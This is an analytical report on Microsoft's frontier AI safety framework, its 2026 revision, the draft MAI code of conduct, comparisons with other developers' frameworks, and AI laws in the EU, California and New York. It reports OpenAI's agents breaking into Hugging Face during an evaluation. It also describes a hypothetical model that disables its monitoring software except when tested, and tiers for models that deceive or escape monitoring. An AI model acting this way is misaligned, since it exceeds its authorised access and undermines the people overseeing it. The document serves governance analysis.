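Safety measures aim to reduce the deployed model's risk to low or medium. Microsoft may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for abuse, publish guidance on the model's limits, or release it first to a small group of trusted users. In November 2026, Microsoft announced a cybersecurity model that it planned to offer to a limited group of customers, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026). The plan resembles the framework's limited-release option, although the article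 does not attribute it to the framework.

Microsoft then evaluates the model again. If the rating is still high or critical, the company has to add more protections. If it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it promises to "pause development and deployment" until protective methods can address the risk. This is the framework's strongest commitment, because it covers training as well as release and has no exception for when competitors press ahead. But Microsoft itself decides whether a risk is sufficiently mitigated, and its own executives or their delegates approve deployment.

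### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The original version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), has the same structure. The table lists the main changes and the most important things that stayed the same.

| Provision | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN weapons, cyberoperations, autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without levels |
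| Models to screen | Those that Microsoft is optimising for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training | Those that frontier AI laws cover, and substantially fine-tuned models |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | A significant jump beyond the frontier in one of the six general abilities, or performance beyond it in most of them | No definition |
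| Timing of screening | During and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months | Adds a check after post-training |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk |
| Outside evaluators | "As appropriate" | As the model's risk warrants, with independent internal experts choosing and some disclosure |
| Levels for the original three capabilities | Four levels each | Unchanged |
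| Monitoring | Includes automated checks of a model's written reasoning, as appropriate | No mention of such checks; adds incident response and reports to regulators |
| Promise to pause | Development and deployment | Unchanged |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | Where appropriate | Within 30 days for material changes |

The revision is stricter in some places and looser in others. It adds a check after post-training, which closes a gap because post-training can greatly improve a model's reasoning and use of tools. It also requires Microsoft to publish changes to the framework within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken the framework quietly. But it drops the fixed schedule for repeating the deeper assessment. Microsoft still screens models every six months, but it may not repeat the deeper assessment for a model that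 has already had one unless something material changes.

The effect on scope is mixed too. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold, so the framework now covers some smaller training runs. But the 2025 version also covered any model that Microsoft expected to be unusually capable, regardless of training compute. A very efficient model could now go unscreened if no law counts it as a frontier model. The framework also doesn't define "frontier capabilities", so outsiders cannot tell which screening result triggers the deeper assessment.

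Microsoft's Transparency Report says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and presents them as greater openness and alignment with new laws. If practice did not change, the missing six-month schedule for deeper assessments has three possible explanations. Microsoft may still follow it without promising to, it may never have followed it, or no model may yet have reached the stage at which it applied.

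In July 2023, before the framework existed, Microsoft (2023) pledged that one or more independent experts would test any new and highly capable foundation model "that Microsoft may train itself in the future" before its release. Both versions of the framework give Microsoft more room to decide what outsiders do, and under the 2026 version outsiders may only review tests that Microsoft has already run.

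### Whether Microsoft wrote the framework for OpenAI's models

The framework's procedure suits a company that builds models, because only a developer can test a model during pre-training or pause its development. Neither version names OpenAI, although a trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP would have seemed to apply mainly to OpenAI's work in February 2025, when the companies' contract still limited the size of the models that Microsoft could train. Microsoft had already made promises about its own models in its 2023 pledge.

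The 2026 version is more explicit, describing the framework in its passages on loss of control and manipulation as one that "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". Microsoft develops first-party models itself and gets third-party models from companies such as OpenAI.

The text is much less clear about third-party models that Microsoft offers unchanged. In 2025, Microsoft promised to screen "any model" above 10²⁶ FLOP and any that it expected to have frontier capabilities. Read literally, those words could include an unmodified OpenAI model. But the rest of the document refers to Microsoft's own models and gives no procedure for a finished model from another developer.

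The better reading is that neither version of the framework clearly requires Microsoft to assess an unmodified third-party model against the thresholds. The 2026 wording could also be read to cover an unmodified OpenAI model, because such a model may well fall under the frontier laws that now define the scope. But the rule on fine-tuning suggests otherwise, since Microsoft would have little need for a special rule covering heavily modified third-party models if it already screened every large one.

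A model that Microsoft deploys but did not develop still falls under the company's general programme, but the main assessment of its most dangerous capabilities would come from the original developer. OpenAI, for example, assessed GPT-6 Astra under its own Preparedness Framework. Microsoft's framework is therefore clearest about the company's duties for models it builds itself, and its coverage is weakest for OpenAI's models.

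### Humanist superintelligence and when Suleyman would stop

Microsoft AI, the division that Suleyman runs and that builds the MAI models, adds its own commitments. Its stated goal is "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman set out in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. According to The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is*, he wants AI that stays under human control and excels in specific fields, such as medicine or clean energy. The company's main example is a diagnostic system that it says solved 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20 percent for doctors.

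Suleyman distinguishes containment from alignment. A system is contained if people can limit what it does and enforce those limits, and aligned if it acts in line with human values and interests. In January 2026 he argued that containment has to come first, because "you can't steer something you can't control". NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that he treats both as red lines in his essay. He has also described a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts independently of people as "the anti-goal".

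In September 2026 he told CNBC that "we should not create something that we can't control", according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’ Could Make*. He went a little further at the end of November, telling Axios, "If we can't align it we should not build it," as The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should* (2026) reported. Read literally, this is a stricter test than control alone, because developers might be able to confine a system they had failed to align.

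Neither statement explains how Microsoft would find out that a model could not be aligned. Developers often discover what a model will do only after building it, so a rule against building an unalignable model needs a test that works during training. The framework would be the natural place for that test, but it has no levels for loss of control. For now, the decision would depend on the judgement of Suleyman and his colleagues.

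After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, he called the incident "a warning shot" and said laboratories should work together to keep control of the technology. He said this coordination would mean disclosing to third parties how capable the companies' models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He also told CNBC that regulation was "not a nasty, dangerous word" and compared it to the work of standards bodies in other industries (Financial Express, *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*).

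Some of Microsoft's products fit the idea of specialised AI better than others. The company announced separate models for coding and cybersecurity in November, but it describes MAI-Thinking-1 as a general-purpose model, so its pursuit of humanist superintelligence still includes general AI. The division's more precise commitment is to give up some capability where safety requires it.

### The draft code of conduct for MAI models

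On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI used *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) to open a six-week public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its models. In the draft, which is about 15,000 words long, Microsoft AI rejects a race towards an all-purpose superintelligence that could evade human safeguards and accepts compromises on "ultimate generality, autonomy or capability", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*.

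The framework covers a model's capabilities, and the code sets out how the model should behave. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes an order of authority in which the code comes first, then the policies of the business that operates the model, then the user's instructions. Operators and users can adjust a model's behaviour, but they cannot override two groups of rules.

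One group, the Absolute Constraints, bars help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations, manipulation at scale, unlawful or mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and other serious harms. Authorised defensive security work is still allowed, including searching for software flaws and testing proof-of-concept exploits. According to the draft, some authorised organisations, such as those in national security, may also need capabilities that ordinary settings do not allow.

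The other group, the Human Control Requirements, covers the model's own conduct. An MAI model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. It must not set goals on its own initiative, gain wider access, get around restrictions in its environment, hide its actions from human auditors, or keep working after its authorisation expires. When it cannot finish a task without breaking the rules, it must abandon the task. This rule addresses the kind of failure that occurred when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on an evaluation.

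The models must also communicate in ways that people can readily understand, both in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and in messages to other AI systems. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), this is meant to let researchers or automated systems monitor how the models work. Microsoft had removed its example of automated checks on written reasoning from the framework seven months earlier, so the code restores part of that idea.

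Microsoft openly disagrees with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about the moral status of AI. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Microsoft's draft code of conduct states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Suleyman argues that a model trained to believe it has rights would be much harder to interrupt or turn off. This is a prediction about how training affects behaviour, so researchers could test it without first settling whether AI can be conscious.

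Microsoft AI plans to measure whether its models follow the code. Its Humanist AI Evaluations begin with 15 behaviours, which it breaks down into smaller traits that an evaluator can score. One scenario tests whether a model is clear about being artificial when a user seeks an emotional bond. Another tests whether it stops a file transfer on request without undoing the completed part unasked. The published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft produced with MAI-Thinking-1, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how an agent would behave on a long task with real computer access.

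NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and acknowledges that written objectives cannot ensure alignment. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company asked the public, among other questions, "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" Microsoft planned to publish a revised version of the code towards the end of 2026.

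### Which of these commitments bind anyone

The clearest contractual commitment binds Microsoft's customers. The Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, a separate document with a similar name, sets rules that all customers of Microsoft's AI services must follow in addition to its Product Terms. It governs how people use the services and does not limit what Microsoft may train.

The Responsible AI Standard and the framework bind Microsoft's staff as company policy. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. But the public cannot enforce company policy, and Microsoft can rewrite it. The only requirements for changing the framework are that the Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, reviews any change and that Microsoft publishes material changes within 30 days. California requires the large frontier developers covered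 by its law to follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty there.

The 2023 pledge on outside testing was voluntary, and Suleyman's statements about when he would stop have no legal force. His statements still matter somewhat because he runs the division that would have to stop, and breaking a public promise is embarrassing. They would not bind a successor or other Microsoft executives who disagreed with him.

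Microsoft AI has not trained its current models on the MAI code, so the code does not bind them even technically. It intends to use the revised code to guide its models from 2027. Help Net Security reports that the code will work alongside the Frontier Governance Framework "where applicable", so it is unclear which MAI models will have to meet both.

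## The critics' position: Microsoft needs more precise and complete thresholds

Microsoft's staff decide whether a model has crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. Critics want developers to write thresholds precisely enough that an outsider with the same test results would reach the same rating. Most of this criticism comes from studies that compare many developers, and much of it also applies to Microsoft's competitors.

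### Why outsiders should be able to check a threshold

A company commits to a threshold before it knows the test results. Once the model exists, the company has paid for the training, may have promised the model to customers, and can see what its competitors are selling. If the threshold has two plausible readings, the company then has a strong reason to choose the more convenient one, and its staff may do so in good faith.

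Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI. They argue that a company that never states how much risk it will accept still sets a limit through the protections it chooses, but outsiders can't examine that limit or notice when the company relaxes it. They want developers to publish a measurable sign of danger, such as the share of expert-level hacking tasks a model completes, and a measurable standard for the protections, such as the share of attempts to bypass the model's refusals that may succeed. If a model showed the sign of danger, the developer would have to meet the standard or pause. The developer would also have to explain why meeting the standard keeps the risk acceptable.

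A draft framework from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, illustrates the value of a published threshold. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 dropped them. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its cyber capabilities. Outsiders could notice this because the draft gave them something specific to compare the results with, which a threshold of "meaningful" help to attackers would not have done.

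Outsiders can check a threshold even if it isn't a number, as Microsoft's levels for autonomy show. A company could also set a precise threshold so high that a dangerous model never reaches it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring would miss this, because they give companies credit for having a commitment even if it is poorly designed. Still, experts can dispute a threshold that is too high only if they know what it is.

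### Microsoft's scores in independent assessments

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent on a criterion means the company doesn't mention it, and 100 percent means the company meets it to the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. The researchers assessed only the frameworks, not other documents such as research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models.

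Microsoft scored 18 percent overall, which was also the median, and shared sixth place with Amazon.

| Dimension | Microsoft | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 25% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

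Microsoft did best on risk treatment, where only Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher. It received 49 percent for its measures to secure models against theft, more than either of those companies, and 75 percent for recognising that its tests must match what realistic attackers could do. It did worst on risk identification, where it tied for last with Naver and Cohere. The criteria on thresholds belong to risk analysis and evaluation, the weakest dimension across the industry. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for quantitative thresholds. The study gives "meaningful uplift", a phrase in Microsoft's framework, as its example of vague wording.

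These scores almost certainly apply to the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework. The researchers finished their assessment before February 2026, and they name Google DeepMind as the only company that covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and AI research together, even though Microsoft's revised framework also covers all four.

The revision also addresses Microsoft's weakest result, its 7 percent score for risk identification. The 2025 version had no section on how the company looks for new risks. In the current one, Microsoft promises to search for them through open-ended attacks on its models, reviews of research, and monitoring of incidents, and to assess how severe and likely each one is. If these additions raised the risk identification score to 32 percent, the best that any company achieved, Microsoft's overall score would rise to about 24 percent. They would barely improve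 its score on thresholds, because Microsoft left the levels for the original three capabilities unchanged.

The overall percentages are a poor guide to how safe a company is. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and a company that adopted the best provision from any framework on every criterion would still score only 51 or 54 percent (the study gives both figures). Before Microsoft's framework existed, a review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university research centre, gave the company 75 percent in a single category, preventing the misuse of models. The two studies used different criteria, so the figures do not show a decline. The SaferAI scores are more useful for finding where Microsoft's text is less specific than its competitors'.

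METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the same twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which also uses Microsoft's 2025 text. Microsoft is one of six companies whose policies contain all nine elements in the comparison, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and a timetable for evaluations. The two studies are compatible because METR records only whether an element is present, while SaferAI scores how much detail the company gives.

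Microsoft is not among the nine companies graded in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence available up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, chose companies by their models' positions on the Arena leaderboard in April, their continued investment in frontier AI, and their region. The winter edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), graded eight companies and also left Microsoft out. Microsoft therefore has no grade to compare with those of its competitors.

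The index makes similar criticisms of other companies. It urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. SaferAI supplied the indicators for this part of the index, so the two assessments are partly based on the same view of what a good framework contains, although the institute's panel of seven experts did the grading. The index also found that all four companies had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own. Microsoft has kept its promise to pause, but Stelling and colleagues gave it no more than 25 percent on this point. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI has updated its ratings since that study, most recently in July 2026.

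### Loss of control and manipulation have no risk levels

Under Microsoft's framework, a model's risk rating determines its security and the conditions for its release, but the framework has no risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation. If evaluators found that a model disabled the software monitoring it except when it recognised a test, they would have no level to assign. The draft code of conduct for MAI models forbids this behaviour but doesn't set a risk rating for a model that breaks the rule. Microsoft could still use its general promise to pause when it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, although it has not defined "sufficiently" for loss of control.

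Microsoft replies that its research on both capabilities is still under way. It adds that the danger of manipulation often depends on where and how people use a model. It also bans customers from using its generative AI services to manipulate others.

The other developers' frameworks largely support this reply on manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's, explains how the company meets the frontier AI laws of California and the EU. It lists manipulation as a risk but sets no levels for it, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, but not manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially and systematically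 change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. But Google calls this level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

The reply is weaker on loss of control, because all three of these companies have written something that an evaluator can start from:

- Google has a level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when, without added protections, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then reviews the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.
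- OpenAI has three tiers. They range from a model that deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests to one so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect it escaping human control.
- Meta describes two outcomes it wants to prevent: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It lists the abilities that could lead to each, such as recognising a test and changing behaviour in response.

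None of these descriptions includes a number, and the tests behind them are immature. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and Meta expects its scenarios to change. But these companies have still published provisional levels, and Microsoft could do the same while its research continues. Google's approach is the easiest to adopt because it requires action when evaluators cannot rule out that a model can undermine human control, even if they have not proved that it can.

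The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a clearer standard. According to the text METR quotes, developers should define measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify. Microsoft cites the code's completion as one reason for its 2026 revision, which added the two capabilities without any tiers.

### What counts as "meaningful" help

Several of Microsoft's high and critical levels depend on whether a model gives an attacker "meaningful uplift". Uplift is the difference between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it. Researchers can measure it by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the model.

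Suppose 10 percent of the group without the model complete the task, compared with 15 percent of the group with it. The model has raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, which is a 50 percent increase. Microsoft does not state whether an increase of this size is meaningful, which tasks its evaluators should use, or how many people should take part.

The result also depends on what the people without the model can use. Suppose 10 percent of people with some scientific training can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021. That share rises to 25 percent with today's open-weight models and 30 percent with a new Microsoft model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the tools of 2021, but only 5 compared with the open-weight models.

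Microsoft's evaluators consider how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI instead compares the help a novice gets with the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI. Under Microsoft's comparison, a series of new models could each add too little to get a high rating, even though together they made an attack much easier. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Google only partly avoids this problem, because it considers competing models later, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

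Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science of evaluation is immature, and its competitors use similar language. OpenAI also refers to "meaningful" assistance, Google to "sufficient uplift", and Meta to a model that could "substantially contribute" to an attack. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Microsoft is also working with government institutes to improve evaluation, including by developing shared datasets and repeatable methods for testing AI systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

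But a company can be more precise without first working out how to measure uplift. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Microsoft gives no comparable figure for the "at-scale" public safety risks its framework covers.

Meta also sets numerical requirements for how well protections must work. For example, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a test with questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. The requirement falls to 40 percent when testers use typical attacks to get around the refusals. A model under attack could therefore give unsafe answers to 60 percent of the questions and still meet this requirement. That looks lenient, and outsiders can say so because Meta published the figure. Microsoft requires protections to reduce a model's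 rating to low or medium, but does not state how often they must work.

### Benchmarks that models outgrow

In the framework's first screening, the leading models should generally score below 70 percent on the benchmarks Microsoft uses. This rule is hard to keep because models now outgrow benchmarks quickly. The Future of Life Institute reports that advanced systems increasingly saturated capability benchmarks in the first half of 2026.

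Microsoft does not name its benchmarks in the framework, but ARC-AGI-3, the test built from unfamiliar game-like environments, shows how uncertain the 70 percent mark can be. According to Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions and 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Whether ARC-AGI-3 meets Microsoft's rule therefore depends on how the evaluators run the test. A single model's score is also not enough to decide, because Microsoft looks at what the best models "typically" score. Microsoft also sets no minimum number of questions, and scores on small benchmarks are imprecise. If a benchmark has *n* independent questions and a model answers a share *p* of them correctly, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 questions and a score of 70 percent, this is about 4.6 percentage points, so the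 usual 95 percent margin is about 9 points either way.

Rising scores alone do not make the screening fail, because the 70 percent rule requires Microsoft to keep finding harder benchmarks as old ones drop out. A saturated benchmark can also be useful to a developer that is behind the leaders. If the best models score 95 percent and a new Microsoft model scores 50 percent, Microsoft learns that its model is well behind on that ability.

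Outsiders cannot check whether Microsoft keeps its tests up to date, because the company does not publish a list of benchmarks or a schedule for replacing them. It also specifies no score that triggers the deeper assessment. A new benchmark makes it harder to compare a model with earlier ones, so Microsoft also needs a way to keep its standard consistent when it changes tests.

Meta first screens a model's cyber capabilities with simple hacking exercises, measuring how often the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). If the model scores below 75 percent in every category, Meta concludes that its risk is moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk high and does not deploy it until evaluators have finished harder tests.

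This screening is stricter than it sounds, because a model can fail most of its individual attempts and still go on to the harder tests. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving each exercise in a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@10 score is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That score reaches 75 percent when *p* is about 13 percent. Saturation is also less of a problem, because a model that solves the exercises easily gets more testing.

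Microsoft replies that general benchmarks are the most useful early signal for now. That is reasonable for biological weapons, where realistic tests are difficult and can be dangerous. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, since Meta already describes a direct screening test with a numerical trigger.

### The same cyber model under five companies' frameworks

A hypothetical model makes the differences between the frameworks easier to see. Suppose its developer gets these results before adding protections:

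- In simple hacking exercises, the model scores 90 percent on pass@10 in every category.
- Within ten attempts, it breaks into a realistic simulation of a large company's network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.
- It finds and exploits unknown flaws in some widely used software, but fails against most well-defended critical systems.
- It helps people with modest skills to mount attacks that they could not manage alone, although open-weight models already provide part of this help.

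The table applies four of the frameworks to these results.

| Company | Likely rating | What the company must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Probably high, but medium or critical is arguable | If high or critical, carry out further review and reduce the risk to low or medium |
| OpenAI | Tier 2 of 3 | Add protections until it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Google | Reaches its only cyber level if the model adds enough expected harm "at severe scale" | Have an internal body review the remaining risk and a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough |
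| Meta | High | Show that protections reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

Microsoft's wording best fits a high rating, because it gives the discovery of unknown software flaws as an example. Evaluators could choose critical if they thought the model helped even an unskilled attacker to find and exploit major flaws. They could choose medium if they counted only what the model adds to open-weight models and decided that this was not meaningful. The choice between high and critical mainly affects security against theft, since both ratings require protections before release. The choice between medium and high, which depends on the undefined word "meaningful", matters more because Microsoft may deploy a medium-rated model under its general programme.

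OpenAI's tiers also require judgement, but the upper boundary is clearer. To reach Tier 3, a model must develop working exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The hypothetical model does neither. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Microsoft's framework has no such rule for uncertain cases, though Microsoft could add one without new science.

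Google's single cyber level requires the most judgement, because the company has to estimate how much harm the model would add. Meta's cyber threshold requires the least, and two evaluators with the same results would probably agree on the rating. The model's 90 percent score is above Meta's 75 percent cutoff, so it gets a provisional high rating, and Meta lists a successful, undetected break-in of this kind as an example of evidence that would confirm that rating. But Meta doesn't explain why it chose 75 percent, and its thresholds for large-scale fraud and biological weapons are much less precise.

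The example is harder to apply to Anthropic. METR lists cyber operations among the risks that Anthropic's policy of May 2025 covered, but the company replaced that policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute still found the company's thresholds too qualitative. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos system is more informative. According to the institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance. The institute lists it among the systems that developers would not release without strong restrictions. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards to the public in June 2026. This shows that a developer can act cautiously without a numerical threshold, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from a published score.

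The comparison partly supports Microsoft's defence of qualitative thresholds. OpenAI and Google also rely on them, and Microsoft's four cyber levels are more detailed than Google's single level. But Meta's approach weakens the claim that a company must give up precision to stay flexible. Meta describes in words the outcomes it wants to prevent, then adds tests and numbers that it can change as evaluations improve. Microsoft already promises to publish information about a model's risk rating and the relevant evaluations. It could publish the tests and pass marks in the same place in advance, and update them without rewriting the framework.

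## The case for law and outside auditors

A precise threshold protects the public only while the company keeps it. Microsoft can rewrite its framework, and it has already renegotiated its contract with OpenAI twice in about six months. Some researchers and legislators therefore want the main safeguard to be a legal duty, with compliance checked by people the developer does not control.

### Who wants binding rules and who prefers voluntary ones

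In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that governments need the authority to oversee frontier developers, and that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote outside audits of frontier developers, similar to companies' financial audits.

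Microsoft has sometimes supported this position too. In its 2023 policy paper *Governing AI*, it proposed that governments license the most capable models. On 13 September 2026 Nadella wrote that AI governance "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", according to The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026).

One argument for voluntary rules is that they can change quickly. A legislature may take years to amend a threshold that new training methods have made useless, while a company can update its tests in weeks. Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU AI Act itself. Microsoft's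 Transparency Report describes concern both that overly broad or prescriptive regulation could slow innovation and that lasting gaps in the rules could undermine trust. Microsoft's staff analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws, which gives some idea of the cost of complying with many different regimes.

President Trump adds an argument about competition with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said in September 2026, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On this view, any rule that slows American companies helps their rivals.

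The argument from speed is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but not to make the duty itself voluntary. The EU put the duty to reduce serious risks in its AI Act and left most of the method to a code that is easier to revise. The competition argument is stronger against a pause than against an audit, which takes a large company relatively little time. Voluntary coordination also depends on governments. Herrera reports that AI executives have suggested an agreed slowdown would need government consent, because it might otherwise break American antitrust law.

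### What the three laws require of a developer

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to "frontier models" and reserve most of their duties for large developers. All three laws use training compute to define which models they cover.

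| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute definition | Presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of company | Any | Most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
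| Start | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

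The 90-day run on 10,000 chips described earlier would use about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The resulting model would be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the two states' thresholds, which the same cluster would take about 290 days to reach. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify this, which partly addresses Newsom's objection. A developer whose model passes the EU threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose such a risk.

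California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California also requires large developers, usually every three months, to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

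The penalties differ far more than the duties. Microsoft's revenue in its financial year to June 2025 was about $282 billion, so an EU fine of 3 percent could exceed $8 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Microsoft takes in as revenue in less than two minutes, so the state laws would have to influence the company mostly through publicity, investigations and the risk of repeated violations.

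The states also leave more to the company than the EU does. California holds a developer to its published framework, but the developer writes that framework and can change it if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. If Microsoft weakened its thresholds, the public would get a notice and an explanation but would have no right to block the change. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have prohibited the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. The EU AI Act requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever its own policy says.

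Microsoft easily meets the states' revenue test, but it counts as a large frontier developer under California's law only if it has also trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Microsoft's signature on the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter, but it lists Microsoft without any restriction, so Microsoft has signed all three.

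Microsoft's best-documented use of the Code so far involves MAI-Image-1, an image generator with little bearing on catastrophic risk. Microsoft reports that it was among the first providers to release a general-purpose model in the EU under the Code, and that it published a data summary and a model card for MAI-Image-1. Those documents satisfy transparency duties but don't show how Microsoft would apply the safety chapter, which is for models with systemic risk.

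That chapter requires more than Microsoft's framework does. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report on its risks and protections. The signatory must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. For a model with systemic risk on the EU market, Microsoft therefore has much less discretion over outside testing under the Code than under its own framework.

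Microsoft's signature on the Code mainly gives the AI Office an agreed standard for judging the company. The Code is not law, even for companies that sign it, but a company that leaves it must still comply with the Act and prove this in some other way.

### How the laws changed Microsoft's framework

Microsoft attributes the February 2026 revision of its framework to these rules. In the change log, it describes a "one year update" after the completion of the EU Code, the RAISE Act and California's law, and links changes in the framework's scope and update schedule directly to regulation.

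The details support this account:

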